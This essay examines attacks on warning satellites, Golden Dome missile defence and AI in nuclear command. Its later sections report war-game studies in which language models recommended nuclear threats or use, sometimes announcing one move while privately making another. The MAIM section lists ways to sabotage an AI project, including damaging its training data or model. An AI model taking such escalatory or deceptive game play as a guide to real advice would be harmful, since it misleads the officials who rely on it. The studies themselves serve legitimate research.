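Most of these satellites also serve conventional forces. A sensor that can detect an intercontinental missile can also detect a shorter-range one with a conventional warhead, and warn the ship or base it is heading for. In a war over Taiwan, China could therefore have a sound conventional reason to blind American warning satellites. Leaders in Washington would know only that they could no longer see a nuclear launch. The same attack by Russia might frighten them more because, according to Stein, Moscow has long treated the destruction of American satellites as part of the opening salvo of a nuclear war.

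How alarming such an attack is depends on how often a state would make it for other reasons. Suppose American leaders in a conventional war think there is a 1% chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and that an enemy preparing one would certainly attack the warning satellites. If an enemy with no such plans would attack them 20% of the time, the chance of a coming nuclear strike after an attack is

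0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.05

If an enemy with no such plans would attack them only 1% of the time, the answer is about 0.5. A custom of leaving warning satellites alone would therefore make attacks on them rarer but much more alarming.

### Ways to attack a satellite

A missile fired from the ground can destroy a satellite simply by hitting it, because the two meet at several kilometres a second. In 2007 China destroyed an old weather satellite of its own about 860 kilometres up, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Russia's test in November 2021 created 1,500, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. The Russian target was below 500 kilometres, where the thin air soon drags debris down, so most of its pieces have burned up, while most of the Chinese ones are still in orbit. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities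 Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 remain in orbit.

Satellites in higher orbits are harder to reach but may not be safe. In 2013 China launched an object that climbed to 30,000 kilometres, and the US Space Force thinks this may mean China already has a basic weapon against satellites in high orbits. Such a weapon would put missile-warning satellites nearly within range.

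No state has used an anti-satellite missile in war. Secure World Foundation found that armed forces in current conflicts use only methods that do not destroy satellites, most often jamming. A jammer near the ground affects only receivers in the area, but one that transmits up to the satellite can disrupt service for everyone who shares that channel. Neither kind leaves debris, and the effect ends when the operator switches the jammer off. Breaking Defense (2026) describes jamming of satellite navigation as rampant.

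Jamming can still affect nuclear forces. According to the US Space Force, American intelligence suggests that China may be developing jammers to target the US military's extremely-high-frequency satellites, which carry both ordinary military traffic and messages for nuclear command and control. If China jammed these satellites to cut off an aircraft carrier, it might unintentionally make the Pentagon doubt whether it could still reach its nuclear bombers.

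Hackers can disrupt a satellite service without reaching the satellite. As Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers attacked the network of Viasat, an American company that served Ukraine's government and military. Fortune (2025) reports that malicious software infected tens of thousands of modems and caused outages across much of Europe. Ukraine blamed Russia. The satellite was unharmed, but many customers could no longer use it.

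Russia has also stationed Peresvet lasers with five of its missile divisions since 2018. They can dazzle the cameras of passing satellites and so hide the movements of mobile missiles. Such lasers could make deterrence more stable, because missiles that an enemy cannot find are more likely to survive a first strike.

The Space Force's fact sheet covers only China and Russia, and it comes from a service that competes with both. Secure World Foundation covers 13 countries and, according to Breaking Defense, identifies the United States, Russia and China as the three with the most significant arsenals.

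### Repair craft that could be weapons

A spacecraft can also attack by flying up to its target. Three satellites that Russia launched in February 2025 came within a kilometre of other objects, according to the US Space Force. In May 2026 four Russian military satellites used a lot of fuel to move close to a Western commercial radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine. They might have been watching it, threatening it or practising an attack.

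Peaceful servicing requires the same skills. A repair craft has to match another satellite's orbit, approach slowly, take hold of it and perhaps move it. In 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 did this with a dead BeiDou navigation satellite, which it towed to a "graveyard" orbit away from working satellites. Two years earlier, an American company's craft had docked with an ageing commercial satellite and kept it in service. Craft with these abilities can also tow away a working satellite or bend its antenna.

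American officials have already described SJ-21 as a weapon. In February 2026 General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said that adversaries had "already put interceptors in space". TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that a spokesperson, asked what Saltzman meant, mentioned missiles launched from the ground and the air, and SJ-21 with its grappling arm. SJ-21 was the only one of these examples in space, and it is best known for removing a defunct satellite.

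In March 2026 a Chinese company launched Xiyuan-0, the first commercial servicing satellite with a flexible robotic arm, to demonstrate repair, refuelling and debris removal. Outsiders can judge the purpose of a visit to another satellite better by whether that satellite's owner agreed to it than by the arm itself. Few such craft are in service, so states would give up little by agreeing on rules for them now.

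### Cosmos 2553

Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 in February 2022. It orbits about 2,000 kilometres up, in a region that no other spacecraft uses. Russia said the satellite was testing how radiation affects electronic components. According to Secure World Foundation's *FAQ* (2024), Mallory Stewart, a US State Department official, said in May 2024 that the radiation there was stronger than in most low orbits but too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described.

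American officials believe the satellite Cosmos 2553 is helping Russia develop a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites, but they do not claim that it carries one. SWP (2025), a German foreign-policy institute, reports that American intelligence has watched such a programme for almost a decade, and that US media, citing government sources, have described a dummy warhead aboard the satellite. Vladimir Putin has said that Russia has no intention of deploying nuclear weapons in space.

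The public evidence fits more than one explanation. Cosmos 2553's unusual orbit counts against an ordinary mission, and a weapon kept in orbit for years would need electronics that could withstand the radiation. But some outside experts think it is mainly a radar satellite, and Taipei Times (2025) reports that it may be both a radar satellite for Russian intelligence and a radiation test. The case for a weapons programme therefore depends mostly on intelligence that the United States has not published.

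In December 2024 the tracking company LeoLabs concluded with "high confidence" that Cosmos 2553 was tumbling. According to the Kyiv Independent, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said this strongly suggested that the satellite no longer worked.

A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage satellites in two ways. X-rays and gamma rays would immediately hit every satellite in direct view, ruining solar cells and burning out circuits. The Earth's magnetic field would then trap charged particles from the blast, and satellites would fly through them repeatedly. In low orbits the particles take nearly 300 days to disperse, and the first 10 to 20 days are the most dangerous. When the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962, the radiation disabled at least six satellites, a significant share of those then working.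 The electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, 1,400 kilometres away.

A nuclear anti-satellite weapon would probably do the least damage to the satellites most important to nuclear deterrence. Secure World Foundation expects America's nuclear command satellites to survive because they are supposed to be hardened, though little about this is public. The weapon would mainly damage unprotected commercial satellites, including those of Starlink, the internet network that Ukrainian troops use. Washington would then have to decide whether a nuclear explosion that had killed nobody on the ground meant that a nuclear war had begun.

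If Russia used the weapon, it would lose satellites of its own and endanger the crews of both space stations. China, Russia's closest partner, has more to lose each year, having launched 368 satellites by June 2026 for two planned communications networks in low orbit. It therefore has a growing reason to oppose the weapon. Russia made only 17 launches of any kind in 2025, and has less to lose from using the weapon than either the United States or China.

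### The vetoed resolution

The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a draft UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed this ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. The treaty does not ban developing such weapons, so the draft went further. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*, the draft also stressed the need for further measures "with appropriate and effective provisions for verification".

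Russia vetoed the draft in the UN Security Council, where thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Lederer (2024) reports in *Russia vetoes UN resolution on preventing nuclear arms race in space* that the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the text "absurd and politicized" and wanted it to cover every kind of weapon. The council had just rejected a Russian amendment to that effect, with seven votes for and seven against.

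The veto suggests, but doesn't prove, that Russia had plans for such a weapon, since a state without them would have lost little by voting yes. Russia had long wanted a ban on all weapons in space and could have gained some leverage by refusing a narrower one. In May it proposed its own resolution against placing any weapons in space, which failed with seven votes for and seven against, including those of France, Britain and the United States. The Americans replied that Russia had just launched a probable anti-satellite weapon, Cosmos 2576, into the same orbit as an American government satellite.

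### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a system to defend the United States against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, would combine interceptors on land and at sea with tracking satellites and possibly interceptors in orbit.

Officials have since described a narrower plan. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave the first public details on 17 September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would link existing systems to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a small surprise strike on American leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology such as lasers and quantum sensors. The target for initial operation is summer 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director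 argues* (2026).

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly able to do what Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO had to invent a design because the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings. Interceptors in orbit account for 60% of its total, and without them the figure falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). If spending were even, the first ten years would cost half of that, or $224 billion. Spending would not be even, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that Guetlein's budget has room for few orbiting interceptors. Guetlein told Congress in April that they would not go into production if they proved unaffordable.

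Twelve companies are nevertheless competing to build the interceptors, and all had passed ground tests by August. Flight tests begin in 2027. Each team that can launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space will receive $126 million, and the first to do it will get $40 million more.

Funding beyond 2026 is uncertain. For 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through a special bill that may never pass. In November senators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget and called for an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money Congress had already provided, but in August Guetlein had warned the programme was at risk.

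### Why so many interceptors are needed

A missile is easiest to destroy in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, because it is bright and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But an interceptor has to be close by, and a ground-based one would often have to be inside the enemy's territory. An interceptor in orbit is close enough only when its satellite happens to be passing overhead, since a satellite 300 to 500 kilometres up cannot stay over one place.

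CBO, as quoted by TWZ, assumed that the system should be able to fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched together. It therefore needs 20 interceptors in range at any moment, and to guarantee that it needs 7,800 in orbit:

7,800 ÷ 20 = 390

So only one interceptor in 390 is in the right place. A simple geometric calculation gives a similar result. If the satellites were spread evenly, one in 390 would be above a circle on the Earth's surface with a radius of about 650 kilometres. An interceptor flying at five kilometres a second covers that distance in a little over two minutes, which is about as long as it would have after the sensors had spotted the launch and someone had ordered it to fire. Its satellite moves at more than seven kilometres a second and crosses the whole circle in about three minutes.

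Drag at that height also brings each interceptor down in about five years, so the United States would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year. Over 20 years it would need roughly 30,000 satellites at an average of $22 million each, or about $660 billion. CBO's full estimate for the interceptor layer, which includes other costs, is $743 billion. Cheaper rockets would not lower the total much, because CBO already assumes very low launch prices and launches make up less than 5% of it.

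An enemy could overload this system far more cheaply than the United States could expand it. Each additional missile fired in the same salvo would require about 780 more satellites, costing some $17 billion every five years, while an intercontinental missile costs a small fraction of that. The United States would need fewer extra satellites per missile if the enemy's missiles were far apart, since different interceptors would be in range of each. An enemy could also attack the interceptors, and would need to destroy only those about to pass over its launch sites. Any attack on satellites could therefore also mean that the enemy was opening a path for its missiles.

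### Defence and retaliation

China and Russia called the American plan deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. They object that a shield may be useless against a full attack but still work against the missiles that survive a first strike.

Suppose a country has 100 long-range missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them. A defence that can engage ten missiles could do little about a launch of all 100. Against the ten survivors, it could fire twice at each. If every shot has a 70% chance of success, the chance of stopping any one missile is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and the chance of stopping all ten is

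0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

There is still a 61% chance that at least one missile gets through, which should be enough to deter any sensible attacker. But the owner's planned retaliation has shrunk from ten missiles to an average of about one. If the owner builds 100 more missiles and the same share survives, it has 20 left, and at least ten get through. The defence has therefore weakened arms-race stability, even though a first strike remains very risky.

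The worry is remote for Russia, which has far more missiles than Golden Dome could engage, many of them on submarines. CBO expects that both Russia and China could overwhelm the system it studied with their current forces, although they might build more to be safe. China's margin is thinner, because its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's and it cannot be sure how many warheads would survive an attack. Both countries also have to plan for what the United States might build later. Stein writes that Soviet planners in the 1980s, facing Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, "assumed the worst—that the system would work".

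American officials reply that a government has a duty to protect its citizens. Saltzman has pointed to Chinese investment in hypersonic weapons, which fly fast and manoeuvre, and has described orbiting interceptors as a way to restore a balance that rivals have upset. Guetlein's priorities give the United States a better argument. A defence against a small strike on its leaders would improve crisis stability, because such a strike would be less tempting and leaders who felt safer could wait longer before ordering a launch. But Trump's original order also named larger adversaries, and Beijing and Moscow cannot know where the programme will stop.

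### Evidence of an arms race

Russia has designed some weapons to get past missile defences. Sarmat, a heavy missile it tested successfully in May 2026, can fly over the South Pole and approach the United States from the south, whereas most American warning radars face north. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a long-range nuclear torpedo. Putin presented all three in 2018 as a response to America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

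Golden Dome could not have been the original cause of Russian investment in nuclear weapons against satellite constellations, although Stein states that it "catalyzed" this investment. Russia launched Cosmos 2553 almost three years before Trump's order, and the Russian military articles that Stein examined mostly date from 2022 and 2023. Stein's prediction that Golden Dome will push Russia further in this direction is reasonable, but it isn't yet evidence that Russia has changed its forces.

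Stein's historical example is a weapon the Soviet Union had from the late 1960s until 1983, which could enter orbit and come down on the United States from an unexpected direction. Stein describes it as an answer to Safeguard, an American missile defence, but its first test launch was in 1965, four years before the United States announced Safeguard. Earlier American work on defences could have prompted the weapon instead. Moscow also liked its unlimited range and short warning time.

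Soviet engineers were already working on lasers and missiles in orbit when Reagan's programme gave their work new urgency and led to new Soviet funding. In May 1987 they launched Polyus, a test platform for a space laser, after less than a year of preparation. It turned 360 degrees instead of the planned 180, so the engine that should have put it into orbit fired in the wrong direction, and it burned up over the Pacific.

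China's nuclear expansion also began before Golden Dome. SIPRI's estimate of the Chinese arsenal rose from about 320 warheads in 2020 to 620 in 2026, and in 2021 satellite images revealed hundreds of new missile silos. China has tested an orbital weapon like the old Soviet one. Worry about American missile defences in general may have contributed to the expansion, along with American conventional weapons and China's wish for great-power status, but Beijing doesn't explain its reasons in enough detail to show how much each mattered.

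Trump's order and Saltzman's remarks both explicitly justify the American programme by the missiles that rivals are building. Some of those missiles exist because Russia feared an American shield. This security dilemma between nuclear forces started decades before anyone divided the markets for chips or quantum computers, so technology blocs did not cause it.

### What limits could verify

Since 2008, Russia and China have promoted a draft treaty that would ban placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there. The United States objects that the draft has no system of verification and would rule out American interceptors in orbit while leaving Russia and China free to build and test ground-based missiles.

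A ban on destructive tests is more modest. In April 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and more than 30 countries have since made the same promise. That December, 155 states supported the idea in the UN General Assembly, but Russia and China voted against it.

States could agree on rules for close approaches, under which they would keep a minimum distance from one another's satellites and give notice before coming any closer.

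| Proposal | What others could check | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty against weapons in space | Whether a state deploys a large, openly declared constellation of interceptors | Building and testing missiles on the ground |
| Ban on destructive missile tests | Launches and debris, both of which many countries can track | Keeping the missiles, or firing them at an empty point in space |
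| Rules on close approaches | Distance, speed and whether the state gave notice | Jamming, cyberattacks and missiles from the ground |

The treaty is the hardest to verify because there is no agreed definition of a weapon. If SJ-21 counts as one because of its arm, the treaty would ban a useful towing satellite. If it doesn't, any state could put weapons in orbit and call them towing satellites. Inspectors could examine every satellite before launch, but armed forces are unlikely to let a rival examine their reconnaissance satellites. The treaty would work best against systems such as Golden Dome, whose 7,800 interceptors would be too numerous to hide.

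The test ban avoids the problem of definition because it depends on whether a collision produces a cloud of debris, which dozens of radars would detect. The ban would protect the space stations and everyone's satellites, but it would do less for nuclear stability. China and Russia have already shown that their missiles work. A missile defence interceptor can also serve as an anti-satellite weapon, as the United States demonstrated in 2008 when it shot down one of its own failing satellites.

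Close-approach rules address the ambiguity itself. If states agreed to stay 100 kilometres from one another's warning satellites, a craft closing at ten metres a second would take nearly three hours to cover that distance, long enough for its target to move away or for governments to contact each other. Private companies can already monitor such behaviour. LeoLabs, for example, worked out without Russia's help that Cosmos 2553 was tumbling. The rules would have to apply only to satellites that match another's orbit and stay nearby, because satellites constantly cross paths in low orbit. The United States would have to accept limits too, because its satellites inspect foreign ones at close range.

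These rules could also make the nuclear ban harder to enforce. A government that suspected a satellite of carrying a nuclear weapon might want to send its own spacecraft to inspect it. Close-approach rules would therefore need an exception for inspections, with the inspecting craft's path and speed agreed in advance so that the satellite's owner did not mistake the inspection for an attack.

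## AI in nuclear warning and command, and the race for advanced AI

After a satellite gives a warning, people have to work out what the sensor saw, tell their leaders, prepare options and pass on an order. AI could be used at any of these steps. A government may also fear that a rival with much better AI will gain a lead that no number of missiles could offset, and may consider attacking before that happens.

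### From sensor to order

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15 minutes. Officers use part of that time to confirm the warning and reach the leader, who may then have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before the warheads land. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), sponsored by the US State Department, examines the risks of adding AI to this process in nuclear command systems around the world.

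Nuclear warning begins with detection, and infrared sensors pick up many bright things that are not missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more than five. Software trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the reflections. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to use tests and simulations to train it to recognise one, and it could fail on something that resembled neither.

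Even a very accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it checks the sky once a minute, never misses an attack, and wrongly reports one only once in a million checks. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so it would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 10,000, the chance that a given alarm is real is

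0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.526) ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 5,300. Now add a radar with the same error rate. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the satellite's, an alarm from both in the same minute is more than 99% likely to be real. But suppose the same AI interprets the data from both, and one in 100 of its mistakes about the satellite data comes with a matching mistake about the radar data. The chance that a double alarm is real then falls to about one in 54. AI could therefore improve each sensor and still make the whole system less reliable.

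Analysts next compare the alarm with everything else they know, such as whether the rival's leaders have gone to their bunkers or its submarines have left port. AI could process far more of this material than people can, and might detect that the usual preparations for war are missing. It could also answer a biased question confidently. In the early 1980s the KGB ran Project RYAN, which collected signs of a Western first strike and weighed them using a computer model. According to the defector Oleg Gordievsky, officers abroad sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. A modern language model would have the same poor evidence, and its fluent summaries could make that evidence seem more reliable than it was.

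A language model could also help leaders by drafting options or by arguing against the plan everyone in the room prefers. Many leaders rarely practise nuclear decisions, so they might gain a lot from this. The main risk is that the model leaves out an option, since a leader with ten minutes to decide will probably choose from those listed.

In target planning, AI could match weapons to targets in minutes rather than hours. A president could then order a smaller strike than the prepared plans allowed, which might prevent an all-out response but might also make a limited nuclear war look manageable. Any plan to destroy mobile missiles would depend on how accurately the software estimated their locations.

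Automation of the last step, passing on the order, dates back decades. In 1985 the Soviet Union put Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", into service. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch the remaining missiles. Perimeter probably helped crisis stability in one way, because Soviet leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real. But a fault in the system could have been catastrophic.

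### Ten minutes to disagree with a machine

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China made the promise jointly in 2024 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). These promises cover the final decision but do not specify how much software may shape the information behind it.

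A person in charge of an automated system is a weak safeguard if that person has no basis for disagreeing with it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had the authority to hold fire, but they had very little time, their screens showed a threat, and their training had taught them to trust the system. Petrov was better placed to disagree because he knew that the satellite system was new and that Soviet ground radars had not confirmed its warning.

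Real control therefore requires time to think and some information that does not pass through the same software. Outside observers cannot easily tell whether an officer has that control. If an officer has agreed with the machine in all of 1,000 exercises, the machine may be excellent, or the officer may have stopped checking. A commander could find out by planting errors in the exercises and counting how many the officer catches.

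### Error, exposure and speed

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often fail to distinguish three dangers that need different remedies: mistakes in a state's own systems, the state's fear that a rival can find its hidden forces, and pressure to decide faster.

A state can do a lot on its own to reduce its mistakes. It can test the software, analyze data from different sensors separately, and leave AI out where it adds little. It also has a strong motive to do so, because a false alarm could start a war that destroys it.

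Nuclear forces that rely on hiding are harder to protect, because the danger depends on what the rival can do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and of AI that could locate every mobile missile launcher. The search for submarines is limited mostly by sensors, including quantum sensors, because software cannot recover a signal that no instrument detected. AI could make a difference sooner on land, where satellites already take far more images than analysts can study.

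A missile truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 175 kilometres if analysts need three hours to find it in a satellite image and an attacking missile needs another half-hour to arrive. The truck could then be anywhere in an area of about 96,000 square kilometres. If software finds it in five minutes, the distance shrinks to 29 kilometres and the area to about 2,700 square kilometres. The smaller area helps the attacker greatly but is still too large to destroy with a few warheads. To destroy the whole force, the attacker would have to follow nearly every truck almost continuously. Decoys and faked signals, which AI can also help to create, would make this harder.

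As with quantum sensors, a government may react to a capability that its rival does not have, because it cannot inspect the rival's software to learn what the software can find, and the rival has little reason to tell it.

Pressure to decide faster can arise even when the software works and the forces are safe. If each side expects the other to plan and act in minutes, both have a reason to cut the time they allow for human review. More accurate software would not solve this. Survivable forces would help most, because a state that can retaliate after an attack does not have to decide within minutes. Exposure is probably the most serious of the three dangers, because a state that doubts its forces will survive has to hurry and so has less time to catch mistakes.

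### What human teams did when nuclear command was vulnerable

Many theorists expect a state that might lose control of its nuclear weapons to feel pressure to use them early. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested this idea in a war game and published the results in 2023. In their game, a cyberattack led to the inability to send a launch order, which AI might also cause.

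The researchers ran 115 games with 580 players. Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. At random, some teams were given a secret way into the rival's command system that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons. Others were told that the rival had such a way into theirs, and the rest were given both conditions or neither. Each team planned its response to a limited crisis, and 97 then planned for a worse one, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

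No team used nuclear weapons in the limited crisis. In the worse one, nine teams did, and all nine had a way into the rival's command system. Among teams with such access, 21% of those without a weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those with one.

The vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious, some because they doubted that their own weapons would work. But to make sure they could retaliate, several gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful cyberattack on the command system.

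Teams with the secret weapon trusted it heavily, although the researchers had told them its effects might not last. In the worse crisis, 82% of the teams that had the weapon but were not vulnerable themselves used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. About 30% of the teams without such a weapon still included one in their plans. Many teams combined the cyberattack with air strikes or other attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

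Only nine teams played, about 70% of the players were American, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves. The researchers also deliberately made the cyberweapon stronger than a real one would probably be. Still, the results suggest that a state's confidence in its own technology may be at least as dangerous as its fear of a rival's. With AI, then, a general who believes new software has found all the enemy's launchers could be a bigger problem than one who fears the enemy has found his.

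### Crisis games between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, against one another and against copies of themselves. Both players moved at the same time each turn. Each announced a move and privately chose the move it would actually make, which could be different, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and told only that player that it was an accident.

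Each model played 14 times, counting its game against a copy of itself as two. The percentages below are out of those 14 and show how often the model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, though it had already chosen extreme moves both times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

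Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines might have thought the model safe. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

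Jensen and colleagues used a much simpler test and repeated it far more often. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers then varied some of the wording and the country the model was advising, which produced 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times, shuffling the multiple-choice answers each time, and collected 380,560 responses.

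In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its responses. Threats were more common, and the share of responses recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. That share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. The gap may reflect differences between the countries' actual nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

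The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not know that a second try might produce the opposite advice.

### What a game can show about a state

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and it looks much more dangerous in Payne's. Some of the difference comes from counting games instead of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in

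1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

or 28% of games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64%, and the rules probably explain much of the remaining gap. Every one of Payne's games ended with a winner, which makes any concession look like a step towards defeat. Real leaders can settle for less. In 1962 the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Payne also gave one of the two states a risk-tolerant leader, so some of the aggression was in the script.

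The multiple-choice test has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out most of diplomacy. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses about arms control and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

Neither study had people answer the same questions, so neither shows whether the models are more warlike than human officials. In an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. Companies have also replaced the tested models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

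Games like these cannot predict what a government would do, because its generals and allies can object and its leaders would lose their own families in a nuclear war. The results apply to states only to the extent that states rely on the models. They are directly relevant to an official deciding whether to buy a model as an adviser, and the inconsistency alone is a good reason not to use such models for urgent nuclear advice.

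### Striking before a rival gets ahead

AI could also destabilise deterrence even if states never use it in command centres. A state that expects a rival's progress in AI to leave it much weaker in two years has a reason to fight now, even if it would prefer peace. The rival might promise not to exploit its advantage, but nobody could enforce that promise later.

The decision depends on four estimates. Attacking looks worthwhile if

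chance that the rival gains a decisive lead × loss if it does × chance that the attack prevents it > cost of the attack

If the loss is 100 and the chance of success is 50%, a state that sees a 10% chance of a decisive lead should attack only if the cost is below 5. If it thinks the chance is 60%, the limit rises to 30. A boastful speech or a mistaken intelligence report could be enough to change the estimate, even if the rival has done nothing new.

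Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously discussed a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries came to accept each other's arsenals. This is some reason to doubt that fear of a rival's AI would lead to war.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could give a state a decisive lead by quickly inventing weapons that make a rival's nuclear forces useless. But the state would still have to build those weapons, and thousands of sensors or interceptors take years to make and launch. A cyberattack on nuclear command would be faster because it needs no factories. The danger is therefore more plausible for states with weak computer security than for those whose submarines and communications can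 survive on their own.

A technology race may be especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, according to a model described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. In the same model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, so the two countries are closely matched by that measure.

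### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of attack could keep the race for advanced AI in check, according to Dan Hendrycks, director of the US-based Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that no state would try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would act because the state might use the AI against them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

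The proposal describes a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage its training data, its software or the model itself.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre, which Hendrycks and colleagues think will probably be unnecessary.
5. The attacker threatens other things that the state values.

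Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this kind of deterrence already exists because data centres are easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities, and not trying to put them beyond an enemy's reach. They also want inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. They think the standoff should buy time for such arrangements, not last for decades.

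Nobody knows where the red line would be, because a training run becomes threatening gradually, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to AI and considers computing power the most promising thing to monitor. Governments could, for example, draw the line at 10²⁶ operations. The American export framework that Washington abandoned in 2025 used that threshold, as do China's draft controls of October 2026, which are not yet in force. But the line would need constant revision, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power.

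Secrecy makes the signals even less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state to understand the ladder, so that nobody misreads an attack. But they also value covert sabotage because it is hard to distinguish from the innocent failures common in training runs. A failure that nobody recognises as sabotage cannot serve as a warning. A company might also mistake its own software bug for an attack by a foreign government.

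A state might also find out about a rival's progress too late. Satellites can detect a huge data centre but not a better algorithm, and once training is complete the developers can copy the model to other sites in minutes. As counter-evidence, Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Ord expects key ideas to leak from AI projects at a similar rate, even under wartime security. Good spies would make MAIM work better, but they would still have to notice the decisive step in time.

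The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A state with secure nuclear forces can wait, but under MAIM a state that waits too long loses its chance to stop a rival's AI project, so a state in doubt has an incentive to act early. In this respect, the proposal looks more like the first-strike problem that second-strike forces are meant to solve.

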